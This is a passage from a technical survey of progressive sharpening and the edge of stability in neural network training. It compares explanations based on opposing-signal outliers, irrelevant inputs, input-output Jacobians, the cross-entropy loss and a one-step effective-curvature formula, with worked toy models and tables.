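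The location of the curvature also fits this explanation. After the first few steps, the sharpest direction in the ResNet lay almost entirely in the first convolutional layer, where a small change in the weights can redirect a large input feature. In a Vision Transformer, it lay mostly in the layer that first processes the image patches.

Opposing groups also occur outside image data. In a GPT-2 language model trained on web text, one group of quotations had the full stop before the closing quotation mark, and the opposing group had it after. Rosenfeld and Risteski also found a pair in a small network fitted to a Chebyshev polynomial at evenly spaced points, a dataset with no outliers in the usual sense. One group was a short interval of inputs, and the other was the inputs next to it. They conclude that what counts as an outlier depends on the network's internal features, but they don't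 define the term exactly.

This flexibility weakens the evidence about causes. Once the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction, the examples most sensitive to that direction will show the largest changes in loss, whatever made it sharp. Selecting examples by their change in loss therefore finds those most affected by the oscillation. The sky-colored square is better evidence about why sharpness grows, because Rosenfeld and Risteski could track the network's response to it before the oscillation began. However, they did not retrain a network without the opposing groups.

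### A toy version of the valley

Rosenfeld and Risteski also prove that sharpening occurs in a small model, which is easiest to follow with a single outlier input z. This input is zero on most examples. On a small fraction p of them it is √(V/p) or −√(V/p), with equal probability, so its mean square over all the data is V. If V is 100 and p is 1%, the outliers have z = ±100. The ordinary inputs x are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The label is w* · x + |z|, and the network is

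f = v(u · x + u₀z).

The outliers with positive z would gain from a larger u₀ and those with negative z from a smaller one. Averaged over the data, the loss is

L = ½‖vu − w*‖² + ½V(v²u₀² + 1).

The best value of u₀ is zero, and the curvature along u₀ is Vv². Gradient flow first shrinks u₀ quickly. It also shrinks the output weight v, because a smaller v reduces the loss on the outliers, so the curvature falls. Then v grows to fit w*, and the curvature rises in proportion to v².

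The layer imbalance determines the final sharpness. The weights start with v = 1 and a first layer of length 1, so the imbalance is zero and stays zero. At the end, u₀ is zero and vu equals w*, so v² = ‖w*‖ and the sharpness is V‖w*‖. With V = 100 and ‖w*‖ = 5, the curvature along u₀ starts at 100, dips, and ends at 500.

In the theorems, several inputs share the outlier feature, and they outnumber the ordinary inputs. The theorems assume that ‖w*‖ exceeds 4.8, or a larger value if there are many ordinary inputs, and that V is very large compared with ‖w*‖. The sharpness then starts between V and 3V, falls, and later reaches at least ⅝V‖w*‖, which is more than 3V. The proofs use gradient flow, so they cover only the growth in sharpness.

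The label's dependence on |z| adds only the constant ½V to the loss, so training would follow exactly the same path without that dependence. The toy model sharpens because z is large and uncorrelated with the label, and the opposition between the groups has no effect. In the argument about real networks, by contrast, opposing signals sharpen the loss more than noise does because the network keeps using them. In the 2023 version of *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski acknowledge that the toy model has no partially useful signal and that capturing one seems to require a more complex model.

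Yoo and colleagues object that Rosenfeld and Risteski do not quantify the degree of sharpening or relate it to properties of the data, and that their theory covers only synthetic data. For the toy model, the two-layer prediction of Yoo and colleagues gives a final sharpness of σ₁²√Q/N. The dataset difficulty Q is ‖w*‖² and σ₁²/N is V, so this equals V‖w*‖, the value found above. The objection still holds for photographs, because Rosenfeld and Risteski's account does not predict how much sharpness a group of sky images should produce.

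### One relevant and one irrelevant input

The finding about background colors led Liu and colleagues to the two-input model. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances V₁ and V₂. The label is simply x₂. V₁ is at least 100 and V₁V₂ is at most 1, so the irrelevant input x₁ varies far more than the relevant one. The network has a single hidden unit,

f = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂),

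and its expected squared loss is

L = ½V₁(vu₁)² + ½V₂(vu₂ − 1)².

Under gradient flow the weights obey

dv/dt = V₂u₂(1 − vu₂) − V₁u₁²v

du₁/dt = −V₁v²u₁

du₂/dt = V₂v(1 − vu₂).

While vu₂ is below 1, the network underestimates the effect of x₂, and the first term of dv/dt pushes v up. The second term pushes v down but is small when u₁ is close to zero. The curvature along u₁ is V₁v², so it rises with v. Liu and colleagues prove that in their setting the sharpness is at least V₁v² and at most 12% above it.

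With V₁ = 100, V₂ = 0.01 and starting weights v = u₂ = 0.4 and u₁ close to zero, V₁v² starts at 16. Gradient flow keeps v and u₂ nearly equal, so both approach 1 and the sharpness approaches 100. At η = 0.1 the threshold 2/η is 20, so gradient descent reaches the edge of stability long before the sharpness nears 100.

Without the input x₁, the sharpness rises only from 0.008 to 0.02. If x₂ and the label are removed, the target is zero, so nothing pushes v up and V₁v² cannot rise.

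The theorem about gradient descent holds under these conditions:

- The learning rate lies between 2/V₁ and 0.1.
- At the start, V₁v² lies between 1.1/η and 2/η.
- The weight u₂ is at least as large as v and as √(6ηV₁)/20, and vu₂ lies between 0.15 and 1.
- The square of u₁ is at most V₂u₂(1 − vu₂)/(V₁v), and at least 1/500 of that.
- After each step, clipping keeps the size of u₁ at or below √10/(6√V₁).

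v grows at the first step exactly when u₁² is below the upper limit. If V₁v² starts below 1.5/η, the theorem guarantees that v then grows at every step until V₁v² reaches that value. After that, the sharpness stays between 1.5/η and 4.71/η. For a narrower set of starting weights, the sharpness always crosses the threshold, as the previous section described. Swings in u₁ then push v down again, which is a form of self-stabilization. Without clipping, these swings sometimes push v so close to zero that training recovers extremely slowly.

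Because V₁v² starts at 1.1/η or more, the theorem covers less than a doubling of the sharpness before it reaches the threshold. The gradient flow calculation covers a larger increase. Liu and colleagues prove that when v and u₂ start equal, for a suitable u₁, gradient flow ends with sharpness of at least V₁ − 1, whatever the learning rate of the gradient descent run. They did not test the mechanism on images by removing an irrelevant feature.

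### Nearby inputs with different labels

If two similar images have very different labels, a network that fits both has to change its output quickly between them. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, propose that this steepness with respect to the input raises the curvature with respect to the weights. They measure steepness by the norm of the input–output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. This norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a small change in the input.

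The first step of the argument is a theorem about slopes. Suppose that the network's output on every training example lies within a distance ℓ of its target. For two examples with targets yᵢ and yⱼ, the outputs then differ by at least ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ − 2ℓ, so the average slope between them is at least

(‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ − 2ℓ) / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

As training reduces the loss, ℓ shrinks and this lower bound rises. The steepest point might lie between the training examples, so the theorem subtracts the amount the Jacobian can vary within a certain radius of each example. The result is a lower bound on the largest Jacobian norm at a training example.

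That radius can be large. For 50,000 examples spread evenly over a ten-dimensional unit cube, the formula gives a radius of about 1.6 at 95% confidence. MacDonald and colleagues did not measure how much the Jacobian varies over such distances in a trained network, so the bound may be too weak to force any growth.

The second step links the Jacobian to the sharpness through the Gauss–Newton term. This term's smaller counterpart, a version of the NTK, is a sum over layers. Each layer's contribution combines the derivatives of its output with respect to its own weights and the input–output Jacobians of all the layers above it. If the upper layers become steeper, the lower layers' contributions grow. Other works had proved such a link at minima of the squared loss. MacDonald and colleagues need it throughout training and for cross-entropy, so they adopt the ansatz, or working assumption, that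 under certain conditions a larger Jacobian causes higher sharpness, and lower sharpness causes a smaller Jacobian.

The sum over layers also shows why steepness and sharpness may not rise together. The sum omits the Jacobian of the first layer, which explains why a model that is linear in its weights can become steeper without becoming sharper. The derivatives with respect to the weights can also change in the opposite direction from the Jacobian. Finally, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs multiplies every term and can shrink.

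MacDonald and colleagues tested the account with label smoothing, which moves the targets closer together by replacing 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others with less extreme values. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.5, the targets are 0.55 and 0.05, which halves the distance between the targets of two classes. A smoothing of 0.75 reduces it to a quarter. They trained an 11-layer VGG and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent, at three learning rates and with five runs per setting. In all cases, more smoothing came with a smaller rise in both the Jacobian norm and the sharpness. Much later in small-batch training, the sharpness without smoothing collapsed because of the cross-entropy loss.

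MacDonald and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, multiplying the inputs by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. With smaller inputs, the Jacobian grew more but the sharpness grew less. The simple version of the account predicts more sharpening, because halving every input moves the examples closer together and doubles the slope required between them. They attribute the smaller rise in sharpness to the derivatives with respect to a layer's weights, which are proportional to the values that the layer receives.

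They also fitted four-layer networks to eight points in the plane, starting some runs from weights that led to a smooth fit and others from weights that led to a rough one. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Activation | Fit | Jacobian norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Rough | 122 | 14,211 |
| ReLU | Smooth | 43 | 9,922 |
| Gaussian | Rough | 327 | 13,518 |
| Gaussian | Smooth | 84 | 18,354 |

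The steeper fit was also sharper with ReLU, but it was less sharp with Gaussian activations. The Gaussian runs varied so much that MacDonald and colleagues hesitate to call this a trend. They suggest that the first layer explains the reversal, because its weights were much smaller in the smooth Gaussian fits and the later layers had to be steeper to compensate.

MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the ansatz is not rigorous. A proof would have to give conditions under which sharpness controls the Jacobian throughout training, and exclude the counterexamples they found. Until then, the account can explain each exception afterwards by measuring the other factors, but it cannot reliably predict when one will occur.

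### Removing the suspected cause

The three accounts overlap more than their vocabulary suggests. In a two-layer linear network with one hidden unit, the Jacobian is the vector vu, and at a perfect fit its length is √Q. If the layers are balanced and the labels hardly use the strongest input direction, the final sharpness is therefore about

(largest mean squared input in any direction) × (Jacobian norm).

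An outlier feature or an irrelevant input increases the first factor, and labels that differ between nearby inputs increase the second. The formula also accounts for the experiment with rescaled inputs. Halving the inputs divides the first factor by four and doubles the second, so the sharpness falls by half. For three balanced layers, Yoo and colleagues' prediction gives a 37% fall. The experiment used cross-entropy and nonlinear networks, so only the direction of the change is comparable.

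The accounts do make different predictions about changes to the data.

| Change to the data | Opposing signals | Irrelevant input | Input–output Jacobian | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the outlier groups | Less sharpening | Less, if they carry most of the irrelevant variation | Less, if they include the steepest pairs | No test |
| Shrink only the irrelevant variation | Less | Less, in proportion to its variance | No reduction, since the inputs move closer together | No direct test on images |
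| Move the targets closer together | Less | Less, because v has to grow less | Less | Less, with label smoothing |

Removing the outlier groups would be the most direct test of the first account. Because smaller datasets sharpen less anyway, a control would need to remove the same number of random images from a second copy of the dataset. This test could show that outliers matter in photographs, but sharpening can occur without them. Yoo and colleagues trained a two-layer network with one hidden unit on just two examples with two random inputs each, and the sharpness still rose to 2/η.

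The experiment by Li, Wang and Li is the closest test of the irrelevant-input account. Labels that followed a weak pattern in the inputs led to much more sharpening than labels that followed the strongest one, so large variation in the inputs causes much less sharpening when it helps predict the labels. Because the inputs were the same in both cases, the experiment doesn't show what happens when the irrelevant variation shrinks.

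Label smoothing does not distinguish between the accounts, because it changes both the distance between the targets and the shape of the loss. In the 2023 version of their paper, Rosenfeld and Risteski cite the same experiment in support of opposing signals, but they explain the result by saying that smoothing reduces the curvature of the loss when the network is extremely overconfident.

The Chebyshev experiment of Cohen and colleagues is cleaner because it used the squared loss and changed only the labels. If the 20 points include both ends of the interval from −1 to 1, the steepest slope between two points is 7.8 for degree 3, 12.1 for degree 4 and 15.9 for degree 5. The Jacobian account gives the right order for the three rises in sharpness, but from degree 3 to degree 5 the required slope only doubles while the rise becomes about fifty times as large. In their own Chebyshev experiment,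 Rosenfeld and Risteski found opposing groups between −1 and −0.5, and these polynomials are steepest near the ends of the interval. Both accounts therefore point to the same examples, and neither gives the size of the rise.

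## How the classification loss raises and then lowers curvature

Most of the theory so far uses the squared loss, under which the sharpness follows the gradients of the network's outputs. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, whose curvature also depends on how confident the network is about each example. The same output gradients can therefore produce a lot of curvature at one point in training and almost none at another.

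### The weight on each example

Take two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and let f be the network's score for an example. The margin is m = yf. It is positive when the score has the correct sign, and it grows as the network becomes more confident. For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss,

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m)) = −log p, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)),

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The first derivative of ℓ with respect to the score has size 1 − p, and the second derivative is p(1 − p). Both enter the Hessian:

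H = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ − (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ∇²fᵢ.

In the first sum, the Gauss–Newton term, the weight on each example now depends on the margin instead of always being 1:

| Margin m | Loss | Slope 1 − p | Weight p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |

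An example with a margin of −5 has a high loss and a steep slope, but it adds little curvature because the loss is almost a straight line there. As training moves the margin from −5 to 0, the second derivative of its loss grows about 38-fold. If the margin then rises to 5, the second derivative shrinks by the same factor.

With more classes, the weight becomes a matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is now the list of class probabilities. For ten equally likely classes, its largest eigenvalue is 0.1. This eigenvalue reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the network splits its probability evenly between two classes, and it approaches zero as the probability of one class approaches 1.

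These limits restrict how much of the growth can come from the loss function. Networks usually start with scores near zero. With two classes, every weight then starts close to its maximum of 0.25, so the top eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton term can rise only if the top eigenvalue of the NTK rises by at least the same factor. With ten classes and fixed output gradients, the top Gauss–Newton eigenvalue could rise at most fivefold.

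### The late drop

The sharpness of the tanh network described earlier fell near the end of training with cross-entropy. To find out why, Cohen and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes from automobiles with the logistic loss and followed the margins of ten images. Toward the end of training, all ten margins rose, while all ten weights p(1 − p), the top eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton term, and the sharpness fell. But when they left the weights out of the Gauss–Newton term, its top eigenvalue, which is then the top NTK eigenvalue divided by n, rose throughout training. A network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes behaved the same way.

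Cohen and colleagues therefore attribute progressive sharpening to growth in the output gradients. Sharpness rises with these gradients under the squared loss, but under cross-entropy the loss's second derivatives, which weight the gradients, eventually shrink enough to offset their growth.

The margins keep rising because the loss of a correctly classified example never reaches zero. Gradient descent can always reduce it a little by scaling up the last layer. For the last layer's weight vector A, gradient flow on the logistic loss gives

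d‖A‖²/dt = (2/n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) mᵢ.

Under the classification loss, every term is positive once the network classifies all the examples correctly, so ‖A‖ keeps growing, although more and more slowly. Under the squared loss, the corresponding growth stops when the outputs reach the labels.

The two-weight model shows how growth in u and v combines with the fall in p(1 − p). If we replace its squared loss with the logistic loss, use a single example with label 1, and keep u and v equal, the output uv is the margin m and the kernel is u² + v² = 2m.

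| Margin | Kernel | p(1 − p) | Gauss–Newton curvature | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.197 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.105 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0066 | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.000045 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

The sharpness dips to 0.22 at a margin of about 1.3 as the residual term shrinks, climbs to 0.30, and then falls toward zero even though the kernel keeps growing. Adding layers does not prevent this final fall. In a balanced chain of D single weights, the kernel is Dm^(2−2/D), which grows more slowly than m², while p(1 − p) shrinks like e^(−m).

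### Measuring the factors separately

Lowell and Kastner (2024), in *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, measured how much the loss function contributes to the growth in sharpness. They trained fully connected networks with six layers of 512 units, using a numerical method that stays close to gradient flow. They used cross-entropy on images, heart-rhythm recordings and sentences, and also squared loss on CIFAR-10 images. After the first ten steps, the top eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton term always stayed within 10.1% of the sharpness.

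The first layer usually contributed most to that eigenvalue, so Lowell and Kastner split its contribution into five factors. One factor, which combines the second derivative of the loss with the size of the values entering the last layer, never grew by more than 2.12 times. Another, alignment, grew by up to 28.97 times. Alignment measures how well the directions that one layer amplifies most line up with those that the following layers amplify most. When alignment is high, a change near the input can pass through the strongest direction of every layer.

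Sharpness rose by at most 5.45 times, so where alignment grew most, other factors must have offset much of its growth. The limit of 2.12 applies to a combined factor, so growing layer values could hide a fall in the second derivative. Even so, the measurements agree with Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that most of the rise comes from the network's gradients, not from the loss function.

### A rise while the kernel stays constant

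The loss function can also produce sharpening by itself. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, from October 2026, proves this for three points on a line, x = −1, 0 and 1, with labels 1, −1 and 1. No single cut separates the two classes. The network has two ReLU units and three trainable numbers:

f(x) = max(wx + b, 0) + max(−wx + b, 0) + g.

Suppose w > b > 0. At each outer point one unit is active and the output is w + b + g. At the middle point both units are active and the output is 2b + g. The gradient of the output with respect to (w, b, g) is therefore (1, 1, 1) at the outer points and (0, 2, 1) at the middle one. While this activation pattern lasts, the gradients and the NTK are constant, so the sharpness can change only through the margins.

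The progressive sharpening theorem allows any learning rate η of at least 0.9 and any number of steps N, provided that training starts as follows:

- b is positive, and w exceeds it by less than ¼.
- The margin of the outer points is within ⅛ of −6ηN.
- Either η is at most 1, or w is greater than 2η.

The sharpness then rises at each of the first N steps and exceeds 2/η for the first time at step N.

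The number 6ηN comes from how fast the outer margin rises. While the network is confidently wrong about the outer points, the slope of their loss is close to 1, so each outer point adds about η to each of w, b and g at every step. The margin w + b + g therefore rises by about 6η per step and is close to zero after N steps. The middle point starts out confidently correct. Its margin, −2b − g, equals w − b minus the outer margin, so it falls toward zero as the outer margin rises. As both margins approach zero, p(1 − p) rises toward 0.25.

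For example, take η = 1 and N = 3, and start from w = 1, b = 0.8 and g = −19.8. The threshold 2/η is 2. The loss is the sum over the three points, not the average.

| Step | Outer margin | Middle margin | p(1 − p), outer points | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18 | 18.2 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 | −12 | 12.2 | 0.000006 | 0.00006 |
| 2 | −6 | 6.2 | 0.0025 | 0.022 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 2.43 |

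Over these three steps, w grows from 1 to 7.0 and b from 0.8 to 6.8. This growth does not enlarge the output gradients, as it would in a product of layers, because the weights from the hidden units to the output are fixed at 1, so no trainable weight multiplies another.

η has a lower limit because the weights p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, which keeps the sharpness in this region to at most about 2.44. The proof guarantees a sharpness of at least about 2.23 at step N, just above 2/0.9 = 2.22. At much smaller learning rates, the sharpness couldn't reach 2/η. Deep networks don't have this limit on sharpness because their gradients can grow.

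The third condition also keeps w larger in size than b for the rest of training, which is necessary for the network to classify all three points correctly. The loss eventually shrinks like 5/(ηt), where t is the number of steps, and the sharpness falls toward zero at the same rate. The model therefore shows both the rise and the late drop in sharpness seen in classification networks.

The theorem's starting point limits how well it explains ordinary sharpening. The network must begin confidently wrong about two of the three points, whereas ordinary networks begin with p near 1/2, where p(1 − p) is already near its peak. Activation patterns change more in real networks than in the theorem. In a ReLU network with 16 hidden units trained to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, units were still switching on and off late in training. The theory also covers only one-dimensional inputs and fixed output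 weights.

### Why results for the squared loss do not carry over

Under cross-entropy, a constant kernel does not keep the sharpness constant, so the sharpness in Cohen and colleagues' width experiments could have changed somewhat even if the kernel had not.

The formulas of Yoo and colleagues and of Marion and Chizat do not apply to cross-entropy either, because they give the sharpness at a minimum. When a network can classify all its training examples correctly, cross-entropy usually has no minimum at finite weights. The loss approaches zero only as the margins grow without limit, and the sharpness then tends to zero. Whether gradient descent reaches 2/η depends on the greatest sharpness along the way, which these formulas do not give.

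With cross-entropy, training can also leave the edge of stability without a change in the learning rate. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) prove this for logistic regression on linearly separable data in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*. If every input has length at most 1, the sharpness is at most the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. That average is at most the average of 1 − p, which is at most the loss. So once the loss has fallen to 1/η, the sharpness is at most half the 2/η threshold, and Wu and colleagues prove that the loss then falls at every later step.

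They show that getting there takes at most a number of steps proportional to η when η is large. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) reduces this bound to a power of ln η for sufficiently large learning rates, with an exponent that depends on the data.

Neither result explains why the sharpness grows. In both, training starts from zero weights, where every margin is zero and every p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25. Because a linear model's inputs are fixed, the sharpness also starts at its maximum. Wu and colleagues call their theory inconclusive about progressive sharpening.

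The choice of loss also affects which examples matter most along the sharpest direction, which is relevant to explanations based on the data. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a ReLU network on 10,000 pictures of automobiles and trucks, once with each loss. They had shifted 50 pictures far away from the opposite class and mislabeled another 50 typical pictures. For each group, they measured the squared component of its loss gradient along the sharpest direction.

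Under the squared loss, the shifted pictures strongly influenced the sharpest direction. Under cross-entropy, their gradient still pointed along it, but their influence fell by orders of magnitude as the network became confident about them. The mislabeled pictures, which the network had not learned to fit confidently, then had the most influence. Outliers that dominate the sharpest direction under one loss may therefore hardly affect it under the other.

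## Must gradient descent reach 2/η?

The explanations so far start from the network, the data or the loss function. Two papers start from the update rule instead. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, argues that gradient descent forces the curvature toward 2/η from any starting point. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, argue that a closely related quantity rises to 2/η "almost by definition". Both arguments use an exact formula for how much one step changes the loss. However, the curvature in that formula is not the sharpness, and the two can behave very differently before training reaches the threshold.

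### What one step does to the loss

Let d = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ be one step of gradient descent, so d = −η∇L(θₜ). If the loss were a straight line along the step, it would change by ∇L · d = −‖d‖²/η. Curvature reduces this fall. Let h(s) be the curvature in the direction of the step after a fraction s of it. Curvature near the start changes the slope for the whole rest of the step, whereas curvature near the end has almost no distance left to act on, so h(s) gets a weight proportional to 1 − s. Taylor's theorem with an integral remainder gives

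L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) = −‖d‖²/η + ½κ‖d‖², where κ = 2∫₀¹ (1 − s) h(s) ds.

The factor 2 makes the weights add up to 1, so κ is an average of the curvature along the step. Litman calls it the effective curvature. Collecting terms gives

L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) = −‖d‖²(2 − ηκ)/(2η).

The loss falls if κ is below 2/η and rises if κ is above it. The descent lemma gives the same threshold, but it only guarantees a decrease when an upper bound on the sharpness is below it. The formula here is an equality and uses the actual curvature along the step.

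We can also solve for κ:

κ = 2/η + 2(L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ))/‖d‖².

We can compute κ from two loss values and the length of the step, without the Hessian, so κ is another way of expressing the change in the loss. Whenever a step changes the loss very little for its length, κ must be close to 2/η.

The one-step formula predates the 2026 papers. In *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) divided the change in loss by η‖∇L‖² and proved that this ratio equals −1 + ηκ/2, in the notation used here. A ratio of −1 means the loss falls as much as expected from the slope alone, and 0 means it does not change. In tanh networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the ratio settled near −1 at small learning rates and oscillated around 0 at large ones.

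### Adding up a whole run

Litman's main step is to sum the formula over a run of T steps. The intermediate losses cancel, which leaves

Σₜ ‖dₜ‖²(2/η − κₜ) = 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_T)).

Write E for the sum of the squared step lengths and divide by it:

average κ = 2/η − 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_T))/E.

This average weights each step by its squared length. The loss is bounded below, so its total drop is limited. If E grows without limit and the loss stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero and the average effective curvature approaches 2/η.

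Suppose η = 0.01, so the threshold is 200, and the loss drops by 1 over the run.

| Sum of squared steps E | Drop that the slopes alone would give, E/η | Average effective curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 150 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 195 |
| 4 | 400 | 199.5 |

In the first row the average is zero, so we learn only that some step had an effective curvature of at least zero. In the second row some step must have had an effective curvature of at least 150. The difference comes from the values in the middle column. The average is close to 200 only if the loss falls by a small fraction of the decrease predicted from the slopes, which happens when the steps mostly go back and forth across a valley.

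Litman then links κ to the Hessian. By the mean value theorem, the curvature along the step equals κ at some point inside the step, and the sharpness at that point is at least κ. So somewhere along the run the sharpness is at least 2/η − 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_T))/E. This is a lower bound at one point inside one step, though Litman describes it as exact forcing of the Hessian eigenvalue. The sharpness could be far above κ at every step without violating the bound.

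In Litman's experiments with a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the average approached 2/η at all four learning rates within 4,000 steps. At η = 0.5, where 2/η is 4, both the effective curvature and the sharpness levelled off near 4.

Litman names two limits of the theory. The theorems require a loss with continuous second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks unless their kinks are smoothed. They also show that the curvature reaches 2/η but do not predict how long it stays there or how the loss falls during that time. The first limit applies only when we interpret κ as an average curvature. If we define κ by the two loss values, the sum is simple algebra and holds for ReLU networks too.

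### The edge coupling

Litman derives these formulas from a function of two points in weight space, the edge coupling:

A(x, y) = L(x) + L(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2η).

Its gradient with respect to x is ∇L(x) − (x − y)/η. Setting this to zero gives y = x − η∇L(x), so one step of gradient descent from x reaches y. Setting the gradient with respect to y to zero gives x = y − η∇L(y), so one step from y reaches x. If both gradients are zero, either x = y is a critical point of L and gradient descent stays there, or x and y differ, neither is a critical point of L, and gradient descent alternates between them forever.

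The alternation starts where a second derivative of the edge coupling changes sign. For the quadratic L(x) = ½ax², moving the two points apart symmetrically to x and −x gives A(x, −x) = (a − 2/η)x². In this direction, the fixed point at zero is a minimum of the edge coupling if a is above 2/η and a maximum if a is below it. Near a fixed point of a general loss, the same sign change happens whenever an eigenvalue of the Hessian crosses 2/η.

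To find the condition for a two-step cycle, let H̄ be the plain average of the Hessian along the step, with every point weighted equally. The gradient changes by H̄dₜ over the step. Multiplying by −η gives the change in the step itself:

dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH̄)dₜ.

The weights return to their starting point after two steps exactly when dₜ₊₁ = −dₜ, which means H̄dₜ = (2/η)dₜ. Litman's Corollary 3.1 misprints 2/η as −2/η, but the paper's proof gives the positive sign. An average curvature of −2/η would triple the step instead of reversing it.

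The two-step cycle of the two-weight model with y = 4 and η = 0.3 is a good test case, with a threshold 2/η of 6.67. The loss is 0.71 at the point with the larger output and 1.73 at the other, and each step has squared length 1.33. The effective curvature is therefore 8.2 on the step that raises the loss and 5.1 on the step that lowers it. These average to exactly 2/η, though each differs from it by more than 20%. For two-layer linear networks, Litman also derives how the cycle grows from zero size as the learning rate passes its critical value. In this example, the formula gives a step length of √(2(y − 1/η)) = 1.15, which matches the exact length.

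Under Litman's second theorem, if the sum of all the increases in the loss is finite, the effective curvature of almost all steps, weighted by squared length, comes close to 2/η. In the example the loss rises by 1.02 in every cycle, so this condition fails, and only the average converges.

Real networks at the edge of stability nearly return after two steps, and the size of the mismatch limits how far the curvature can be from the threshold. The plain average curvature along the step differs from 2/η by at most

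‖θₜ₊₂ − θₜ‖/(η‖dₜ‖).

In Litman's runs, the ratio of the two lengths fell to about 0.15 at the edge of stability, which puts this average curvature within 7.5% of the threshold. During smooth descent, successive steps are almost equal, so the ratio is near 2 and the bound allows any average curvature from 0 to 4/η.

Regis (2026), in *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability*, extended the edge coupling to gradient descent with momentum. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, used it to derive smooth flows that follow training at the threshold, and they credit Litman with helping to explain why the sharpness goes to 2/η. The edge coupling describes the oscillation well, but the formula for the average can be derived from just a Taylor expansion of the loss.

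### Directional smoothness

Islamov and colleagues reach the same one-step formula by a different route. In *Directional Smoothness and Gradient Methods*, Mishkin, Khaled and colleagues (2024) wanted guarantees for gradient descent that do not depend on the worst curvature on the loss surface. They replaced the global bound ℓ with numbers, called directional smoothnesses, that depend only on the loss along the segment between two successive points. Islamov and colleagues take the tightest version and let it be negative, which for ordinary gradient descent gives exactly κ.

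They start from the observation that in many training runs the loss first falls steadily and then oscillates, while the gradient does not vanish. A falling loss means that κ is below 2/η, and an oscillating loss means that κ keeps crossing 2/η. So κ must start below 2/η, rise to it and then oscillate around it.

The argument starts from the observed behavior of the loss and derives a statement about κ, so it doesn't explain why the loss starts to oscillate. Cohen and colleagues had already found that, in ordinary gradient descent, this happens because the sharpness has grown past 2/η.

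In experiments by Islamov and colleagues, directional smoothness stays near zero under ordinary gradient descent while the sharpness climbs, and it starts to rise toward 2/η only after the sharpness has crossed that threshold. The order differs for some other update rules. Under gradient descent, the rise in directional smoothness, which follows almost by definition, is therefore separate from progressive sharpening and happens later.

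The same behavior appears on the quadratic loss from the first section, which has curvatures 20 and 1, when η = 0.11 (so the threshold 2/η is about 18.2) and the starting error along the sharp direction is as tiny as before.

| Step | Effective curvature κ | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 20 |
| 13 | 10.2 | 20 |
| 17 | 18.3 | 20 |

The loss falls until step 17 and rises from then on. The effective curvature κ rises from 1 to above the threshold, although the Hessian never changes. At first the steps point almost entirely along the flat direction, so the large curvature along the sharp direction barely affects κ. Once the growing error along the sharp direction dominates the gradient, κ approaches 20. Because κ can rise on a quadratic, where progressive sharpening can't occur, a rise in κ is not evidence of progressive sharpening.

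The same reasoning explains why κ is small in ordinary training before the sharpness reaches 2/η. Below that threshold, any error along the sharpest direction shrinks quickly, so the steps run mostly along flatter directions. In experiments by Ahn and colleagues, directional smoothness (they used the plain average along the step) likewise stayed very small in stable runs and hovered near 2/η in unstable ones.

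### Runs that never reach the threshold

The average effective curvature approaches 2/η only if E grows without limit, which doesn't happen in a stable run. Take L(x) = ½ax² with a = 50, η = 0.01 and a start at x = 0.2. The loss falls from 1 toward 0, and each step halves the distance to the minimum. The squared steps are 0.01, 0.0025 and so on, so over infinitely many steps E = 0.0133. The formula gives an average of 200 − 150 = 50, which is the true curvature at every step, so the curvature stays well below 2/η = 200 however long gradient descent runs.

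In a run with bounded loss, either the squared steps have a finite sum or the average effective curvature tends to 2/η. Litman's claim that gradient descent must go to the threshold "from arbitrary initialization" holds only in the second case.

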